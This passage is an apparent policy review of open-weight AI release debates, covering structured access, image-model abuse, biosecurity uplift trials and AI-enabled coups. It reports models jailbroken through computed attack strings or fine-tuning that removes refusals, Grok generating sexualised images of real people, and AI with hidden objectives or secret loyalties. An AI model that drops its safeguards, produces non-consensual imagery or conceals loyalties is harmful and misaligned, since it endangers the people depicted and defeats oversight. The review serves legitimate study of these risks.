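In 2019, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful in everyday life. AI that imitates humans tends to exploit social habits like this one, which people cannot change quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

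Their argument rules out the assumption that openness helps defenders everywhere because it helps them in software, but it doesn't settle whether open models are dangerous in general. An AI model that finds flaws in programs does harm to software, which can be patched, so it may belong in the table's first row. Harms that can't be patched can still be limited, as police and courts limit many crimes that no one can make impossible.

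### Structured access

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, to users it had approved. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this into a general proposal to let people use a model's capabilities without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it.

Shevlane first argues that publishing only part of a system cannot give users enough technical know-how for good uses without also enabling bad ones. Microsoft's researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to make it write. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full. Shevlane classes GPT-2's staged release as partial publication too. The smaller versions were less dangerous only because they were worse at everything,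 and nothing stopped users from modifying them.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may do what with the model. OpenAI allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged doubtful ones case by case. *Modification and reproduction controls*, such as limits on how many questions each user can ask, stop people from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own copy. Researchers had tried to build such controls into downloadable models, for instance by encrypting the weights or making a model fail if anyone adjusted it, but Shevlane expected this to be difficult.

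A developer can also change its rules later. Shevlane counts this as a strength, since the developer can withdraw a capability that proves harmful, but it can relax the rules just as easily. In 2021 OpenAI was keen to stop customers from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3, and in November 2022 it launched one itself, ChatGPT.

An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. He adds that a free download lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it, and that it may mostly benefit those who are already strong, just as cheap handcuffs help the police more than the people they arrest. These are fair points against the idea that open release is automatically democratic, but Shevlane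 is defending a regulated version of structured access that hardly existed in 2022. Outside researchers depended on the companies' goodwill, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) was still asking how to keep such schemes from favouring institutions that were already well placed.

### Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and kept it on its own servers with filters against explicit content and pictures of public figures. Four months later the London company Stability AI openly released Stable Diffusion, which did much the same job. Both are diffusion models, which start from random visual noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the description remains.

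Stability AI also planned its release in stages, but the model's weights leaked during the first stage. Just over a thousand researchers received access in early August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) dates the leak to 12 days after the first hosted release. The public release followed on 22 August, and Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that the company had "released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model at home for free. The licence forbade various harmful uses, but nobody could check whether users complied, and users could switch off the filter for explicit images by changing a line or two of code.

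Artists and programmers built tools on Stable Diffusion within weeks, and academics could study how it worked without asking a company for permission. Because its training images came from a public list, researchers at Stanford could search the list in 2023, and they found more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked DALL-E 2's training images in the same way.

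Stability AI could not undo its release of Stable Diffusion by changing later versions. It removed explicit pictures from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022, but many users disliked the result and stayed with the older version. In 2024 the start-up Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face, but copies were soon available elsewhere.

### Sexual images since 2022

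The fears about image models have most clearly come true in sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, has monitored AI-generated images since early 2023. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14 per cent in a year. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, while still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,500.

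The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. That comparison exaggerates the rise because 2025 was a low year for still images. The monthly rate in 2026 is a little less than double the 2024 rate.

These figures count what analysts found, which depends on where they looked and what the public reported, so they don't measure how much material exists. The IWF has a second indicator in Report Remove, which lets British children ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, in the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes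 may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

Open-weight models seem to be heavily involved in the abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts say that several open video models came out in 2025 and were instantly popular with offenders. They are relying on observation, because the charity doesn't systematically record which model made an image. They also describe offenders using powerful hardware and methods that take months to learn, so the best-made material still requires effort. The UK has made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce such imagery. Police can therefore act when they find a specially trained copy, but the general model it came from remains legal and available.

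The typical tool for making sexual images of adults without their consent is a "nudification" website, which removes the clothes from an uploaded photograph. Its users don't need a graphics card or any skill. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most visited sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the European Union. He and his co-author Benjamin Shultz tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. At least two sent the photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An open model can therefore do harm through a website run by someone else, even if the person using the site has never heard of open weights.

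Closed services have caused the same harm when their owners allowed it. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The safety of a closed model depends on its owner's choices, but the owner can still restrict it after release, as X then did.

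Politicians are among the targets. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament for *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That is about one in six of the women, but the count includes very different cases. The researchers found manipulated images online for eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages that showed the member's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. Other entries were leftover search results for pages that may never have held an image. Even so, if women in politics have to expect this far more than men do, some may decide not to stand for office, which would damage a democracy even without a dramatic event.

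The EU banned such systems from 2 December 2026 through an amendment to its AI Act. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the rules, which forbid marketing or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. They also forbid systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must build in safeguards before they put a system on the European market.

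On the first day of the EU ban, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten biggest sites from Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth operated under Estonian law, and that the European Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such tools from spreading. A few days is too short a time to judge any law. Regulators can put pressure on the mainstream companies that the sites rely on for hosting and other services, but someone running a model at home doesn't need those companies. Shultz and colleagues had urged the EU to deal with the misuse of open-weight models as well.

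### Voices and elections

Voice fraud has become an established crime, though its size is uncertain because victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call in which the colleagues he saw and heard were fake. Closed services sell much of the technology. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* examined six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent and relied on little more than the customer's word. Withholding model weights would not affect these services. Their owners could require a live recording of the speaker, but a determined fraudster could then use an open voice model.

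The recorded harm from political deception, the fear that GPT-2 made famous, is much milder. Before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden won anyway, and the consultant faced a fine of six million dollars. The audio came from a closed service, ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a party leader discussed how to rig the vote. His party lost, and some commentators blamed the recording, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

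Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) reviewed a year's worth of such cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five covert propaganda campaigns, and judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its models. OpenAI's evidence covers only closed models, and it can't detect a slow loss of trust in genuine recordings. But a campaign has to reach the public to have any effect, and the studies of 2024 found no election that deepfakes clearly decided.

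The difference between sexual images and propaganda probably comes from what each needs to do harm. A fake nude of a schoolgirl hurts her even if everyone in her class knows it is fake, and it needs only a few viewers. Propaganda has to reach many people and persuade them, in competition with everything else they read. Text and pictures were already easy to produce before AI, but attention and belief were scarce, and a generative model doesn't supply them.

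Music shows the same limit. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays. Deezer labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, though listeners may not have wanted them anyway. Up to 85 per cent of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, generated by people using bots to collect royalties. The best-known music generators, Suno and Udio, are closed services, so open weights account for little of this music. Deezer can limit its spread because every track on the service has to pass through its catalogue, but there is no similar checkpoint for a faked photograph sent from one teenager's phone to another's.

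## 2023 and 2024: The LLaMA leak and the biological weapons dispute

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files as a BitTorrent download on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks.

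Hobbyists took up LLaMA as quickly as they had Stable Diffusion. By mid-March one programmer had the smaller versions running on a laptop. For less than 600 dollars, a group at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, an early case of distillation. They called the result Alpaca, and in a small blind comparison they preferred its answers about as often as the OpenAI model's.

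In May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". The engineer argued that outsiders were doing with a hundred dollars what Google struggled to do with ten million, and that people would not pay for a closed model when a free one was nearly as good. He thought Meta had gained most from the leak, because the world was now improving its model for free. He was right that a given level of performance soon becomes cheap, but too confident about the frontier, where the strongest models are still closed in late 2026. Researchers at Berkeley found that imitations like Alpaca copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy.

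On 18 July 2023 Meta deliberately released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. Almost anyone could use it commercially, except companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users. Zuckerberg argued that openness would make AI safer, because more people could find and fix problems. Open release was now the policy of the largest AI developer that favoured it, and critics had to say what limits such a policy should have.

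### The case for holding some models back

The fullest answer came that autumn from Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", because they could help people build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. Such models might become safe to release later, once defences had improved. The paper did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish.

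They used Shevlane and Dafoe's framework to argue that openness helps attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, and added several points of their own, including one about cost. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model had cost Meta between 1.7 and 3.4 million dollars to train, while anyone could rent enough hardware to run it for about 4 dollars an hour. Serving millions of customers is expensive, but an attacker may need only a few good answers.

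People usually install a security patch because it protects them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes something that some users want. The people most likely to misuse the model therefore have the least reason to install the update.

Open weights can also help people attack closed models. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The developer of a closed model can at least fix its own service once such an attack is discovered.

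Seger and colleagues did not want to lose the benefits of openness, so they looked for other ways to provide each one.

| Benefit of openness | Alternatives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Access for vetted auditors, staged release through the developer's own servers, rewards for reporting faults | Developers may choose friendly auditors |
| Faster progress | Special access for researchers that lets them fine-tune the model, downloads for approved partners, prizes for beneficial uses | Approved partners may leak the weights |
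| Shared control over AI | Citizens' assemblies, a controlling share held by a public trust, regulation | Companies must give up power, or governments must make them |

The proposed staged release differs from the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 in that the developer keeps every version on its own servers while it watches how people use it. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, it learns that open release would be dangerous, because users could remove them. This is a useful test, and its main drawback is delay.

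Letting approved partners download a model's weights is harder to defend. Meta had tried nearly the same thing with LLaMA, and the weights leaked in about a week. Seger and colleagues acknowledge the danger and ask for careful vetting, but a single careless or disloyal partner is enough to cause a leak. Rewards for reporting faults also had modest results. An early OpenAI scheme drew more than 1,500 submissions but found little that the company's own testers had missed.

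The case for restraint depends on whether models give people dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack. Biology became the main test case because a pandemic virus could in principle let one person kill millions.

### The first experiments

In June 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named viruses that might cause a pandemic and suggested ways to get them. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the students would have found as much in an hour with a search engine.

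That October, Anjali Gopal and colleagues, several of them from the same research group, tested an open-weight model to study whether openly releasing later models could put pandemic viruses within many people's reach. At a hackathon, seventeen participants pretended to be terrorists who wanted the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Each could question the ordinary Llama 2 and a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing requests. The ordinary version usually refused, but the modified one gave some participants nearly all the key information about obtaining the virus.

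The hackathon showed that users could remove Llama 2's refusals and that the model had learned some sensitive material. It could not show that the model helped participants more than the internet would have, again because no group used the internet alone. Much of the information participants got from the model came from published science, and nobody tested whether they could have put it to use.

Two studies in January 2024 added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. The research organisation RAND formed twelve main teams of three people to plan biological attacks in four invented scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Members spent up to 80 hours each over seven weeks, and experts then judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the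 other scored slightly lower. All the plans had serious flaws. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.64 for RAND's comparison, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64 per cent of the time.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half used the internet and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the gain in accuracy as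 mild at most and not statistically significant.

These two studies are too limited to show that the fear was groundless, though many people cited them as evidence that it was. Both had low statistical power, so they would probably have missed a real effect of modest size. RAND's teams also used public models that often refused to help, which makes the result weak evidence about a model without refusals. OpenAI avoided that problem for its biologists by giving them a research version of GPT-4, but it was testing its own product. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of 2026. The studies do show that the models of the time gave no dramatic advantage in planning on paper.

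### Novices in the laboratory

Besides planning, laboratory biology requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A novice with perfect instructions may still contaminate every sample.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of its kind. Most of them worked at Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts, mostly without human guidance. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from OpenAI,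 Google and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). More people with models succeeded at growing cells, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

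Few people had expected this. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them.

The low success rates also make the trial hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues calculate that if access to models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models hinder people, to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect on novices unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.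 Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) changed the explanation for the poor results. The three researchers, with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on one task in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting the practical work. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Since only 12 finished the task, lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, often because the models had given bad advice. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 41 per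 cent, not 21 per cent. The true rate for an average novice may be lower, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This weakens the reassurance the trial gave, because better advice would remove an obstacle that many had mistaken for a lack of skill. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Nobody has yet published a trial of the same size with 2026 models to settle the question.

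### Larger gains at the computer

AI has a much clearer effect on tasks that people can finish at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted. The models often did better still without a novice.

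The sample was small and participants knew which condition they were in, but those faults alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect. Almost 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This complicates both sides' arguments, because it suggests that models spread biological knowledge and that closed models were already doing so. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who wanted to make weapons. As those safeguards get stronger, an equally capable open model adds more to the risk.

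Gupta and colleagues tested one of Amazon's models before its release, in a study with usable data from 527 participants who had little specialist training. Each participant wrote a plan for an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used the model to revise an earlier one.

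The model made a material difference to the radiological plans but not to the biological ones, although the experts rated its advice as at least as good as an expert's in 19 per cent of the biological plans. The strict rules for what counts as a material difference guard against false alarms but make a real effect easier to miss. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its content filter, and a further test found no material uplift. The filter would not have helped if Amazon had released the weights.

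People with some biological training may be more worrying than novices. Chan and colleagues expect them to gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did. A 2026 trial by Anthropic also found a significant gain in planning among biologists with doctorates, who scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans had flaws. Experts are much rarer than novices, but they need less help to become dangerous, and the large laboratory trial did not test them.

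### Marginal risk in six steps

Most of this evidence did not exist when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published their paper on open models in early 2024. They thought people were talking past each other because some compared open models with a world without AI, while others compared them with search engines or closed models. They proposed six steps for working out marginal risk, which are applied below to a novice who wants to make a known pandemic virus with a downloaded model.

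1. State the threat precisely. "Bioterrorism" is too broad, because a lone beginner, a trained biologist and a government laboratory need different kinds of help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. The novice can already read scientific papers, watch videos and question closed models. Specialised biological software matters too. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5 per cent of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open.
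3. Describe the existing defences. Many companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for, and doctors and public health agencies look for unusual outbreaks. The checks have gaps, since many of them depend on recognising a sequence similar to a known hazard.
4. Measure what open models add. The estimate of 1.4 from the laboratory trial is a starting point. It compares unfiltered models with the internet, so it probably overstates what an equally capable open model would add for someone who can also get help from a closed one.
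5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Governments could require every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders, which would obstruct attackers whatever model they used. Making and distributing a vaccine against a new epidemic would take much longer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This example assumes a person working alone with a model no better than those of mid-2025. A trained team with a model from late 2026 might get a very different answer.

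The steps suggest a small or moderate increase from a low starting level for a novice in 2025. They give no good estimate for the trained team, because nobody has measured such a team's performance in a laboratory.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, which covered phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, and sexual images of adults and of children. The studies generally identified a threat clearly, but most did not work out how serious it already was or what open models added. The organisers of the hackathon with Llama 2, for example, did not establish how much participants could have found online. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks also fell short. The study of child sexual abuse material, by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection organisation Thorn, fared best because it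 cited images that offenders were already making with open models.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research was too limited to show whether open models made most of these threats worse. They did not conclude that the models were safe. Their criticism was fair in 2024, and later trials improved partly because researchers added the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues had called for.

The framework can still mislead people if they treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Waiting is riskier with open weights because some of the best evidence of harm appears only after release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

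### When small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues also give an objection to relying on marginal risk alone, which is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of some attack by 5 per cent compared with the model before it. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but after twenty releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was.

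The problem arises because the baseline moves with every release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the baseline for the marginal risk of Beam, the open-weight model the company released in November 2026. A small trial found no significant uplift. This is a sensible way to assess what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, but it doesn't show whether the two models together have made the world more dangerous than it was in 2023.

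Marginal risk is therefore a better guide for one developer than for a government. A developer who publishes the fifth model of a given ability probably changes little. A government sets rules for all five, and those rules may determine whether the first one appears. A government therefore also needs a fixed comparison, such as what people could do with the internet before they had language models. Zhang notes that common baselines are often hard to establish. Researchers who want a comparison group without AI now have to block the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, as Hong and colleagues did.

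The objection also has limits, because risks do not always accumulate. Another model that gives the same advice may help nobody new, and defences may improve between releases. Cumulative risk matters most when each model is a little more capable than the last, which has been the usual pattern.

### The US government decides to watch

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its report on 30 July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor such weights closely and prepare to act, but not restrict them for the time being.

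The NTIA advised against immediate restrictions mainly because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify them, though the evidence was also too limited to rule them out for the future. The agency gave weight to the benefits of open weights as well, which let small companies compete, researchers examine models without asking permission, and people use AI without sending private data to a supplier. Restrictions in one country would do less good if developers elsewhere kept releasing comparable models.

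The NTIA wanted the government to monitor open models by running its own tests and supporting outside research. If the results crossed a warning threshold set in advance, the government would restrict that class of models or take other measures. The NTIA also suggested tracking how far open models lagged behind closed ones, since officials could use that time to study a capability before it appeared in a model anyone could download.

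This was a reasonable conclusion given the evidence of mid-2024. The best controlled studies had found no significant uplift in biology, and the most alarming experiment had no comparison group. But the policy works only if good evidence arrives before a dangerous release, and good evidence takes a long time to produce. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work and cost 1.9 million dollars, according to an organiser's account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The organiser suggests regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. He adds that this suits only releases a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open weights.

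The recommendation also depended on continued government monitoring. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after the report appeared. Zhang, writing in June 2026, found that officials still had no clear procedure for moving from monitoring to restriction.

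## 2023 to 2026: Openness as a check on concentrated power

Many supporters of openness thought that studies of marginal risk left out the risk that whoever controls a closed model may abuse that control. Three people made this case to a wide audience: Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai; Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

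### Howard, Buterin and Zuckerberg

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responded to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose writers were connected with OpenAI or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for building them.

Howard starts from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no computer maker can guarantee that its customers won't write blackmail letters. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to let the public use only a restricted service, not the model itself. People inside the company that holds the weights can still use the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those insiders gain a large advantage over everyone else, including the regulators, and they can use the model to build a better one.

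Howard argues that under licensing, everyone who cares about money or power will want full access to AI. A large company or a state can train its own model, which he thought in 2023 would cost about 100 million dollars, and criminals can get one through bribery or theft. Ambitious people will look for jobs in the AI companies or on the licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world. Licensing would therefore fail to keep AI from dangerous people, and would mainly exclude those who can't afford to train a model and wouldn't steal one. Howard would rather regulate risky uses, protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories, and make people disclose when they connect AI to such places.

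He thought this mattered only if AI proved to be very important. Yet he told regulators that they had time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. That figure looks far too low in late 2026, which weakens his advice not to hurry more than his warning about power.

Buterin published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes Buterin's complaint about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people, and preferring those that don't need a central authority. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential and *acc* for acceleration.

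Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, his revision a year later, explained why he wants both decentralisation and defence. He argued that people who spread technology without caring about defence may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear. But where attack is easier than defence, they face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then never gives up power. People who want defence under central control forget that the central authority can be the source of the danger. His example is Covid-19, which government-funded research may have caused, and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge was airborne. Buterin therefore does not support releasing everything, and he criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence.

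Zuckerberg's essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" appeared in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that replaced most of its commercial rivals on servers. He acknowledged that openness also suited Meta, because its business didn't depend on selling access to models and he disliked relying on companies such as Apple that set rules for his products. On safety, he repeated his argument that outsiders help to find faults, and added that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to stop smaller bad actors.

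Meta's commitment weakened within about a year. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models to itself, citing "novel safety concerns". The retreat of its most powerful advocate doesn't make the argument false, but a public that relies on a company's generosity to prevent a monopoly has little protection if the company changes its mind.

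The three writers combine claims that can be true or false separately:

- Control of AI by a few people is a catastrophic risk in its own right.
- Many independent defenders find and fix more weaknesses than a few.
- Outside scrutiny makes models safer.

### How a small group might do without everyone else

Howard explains why access to the best models would become concentrated, but says less about how the people with that access could take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how they could.

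Even dictators need soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests, officials to collect taxes and engineers to run the power grid, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could exploit such AI, and open release affects each differently.

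| What the group has | How it helps them seize power | What open weights would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys one leader | Machines replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order | Very little, because the leader chooses which systems the state uses |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Systems that seem to serve the state act for someone else at a critical moment | Outsiders could search the weights for hidden behaviour, if the state uses the published version |
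| Sole access to the best AI | The group plans, hacks and designs weapons better than anyone who might resist | Rivals would have similar abilities, if the published model is recent and they can afford to run it |

Suppose a president has 100,000 armed drones and orders the supplier to make them obey him personally. His opponents would be helped by a rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders from anyone, and by controls that stop a single person from changing that rule. They would gain almost nothing from having the drones' software on their laptops. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends such safeguards, as well as auditing AI for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the strongest capabilities. Parliaments, courts and rival agencies would have to insist on these measures, and publishing weights doesn't give those bodies any new authority.

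Inspection could matter most for detecting secret loyalties. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and a person who plants a real loyalty will try harder to hide it. The result also suggests that weights alone may not be enough, because some of the successful work used the training data, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) makes the same point in its title, about the needs of science and society.

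Open release protects best against a group with sole access to a powerful model, the situation closest to what Howard feared. A laboratory whose AI can break into any ministry's computers is less threatening if the ministry can use a comparable model to look for the same weaknesses. But the ministry could also get that protection by contracting with a second closed laboratory. Competition among developers therefore provides some of the protection that supporters credit to openness.

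Openness can also help people who want to concentrate power. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, points out that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. A ruler who could never train a model can download one, and no foreign company can cut off his access. Widespread access may therefore make power less concentrated worldwide but more concentrated within particular countries.

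The coup scenario is still a forecast. In late 2026 no army can replace most of its soldiers with machines, and a seizure of power would still need many human accomplices. Their ability to refuse is a check that could weaken long before it disappears. A secret police force that uses AI to read everyone's messages needs far fewer officers, which leaves fewer people who might refuse.

### Weights without computing power

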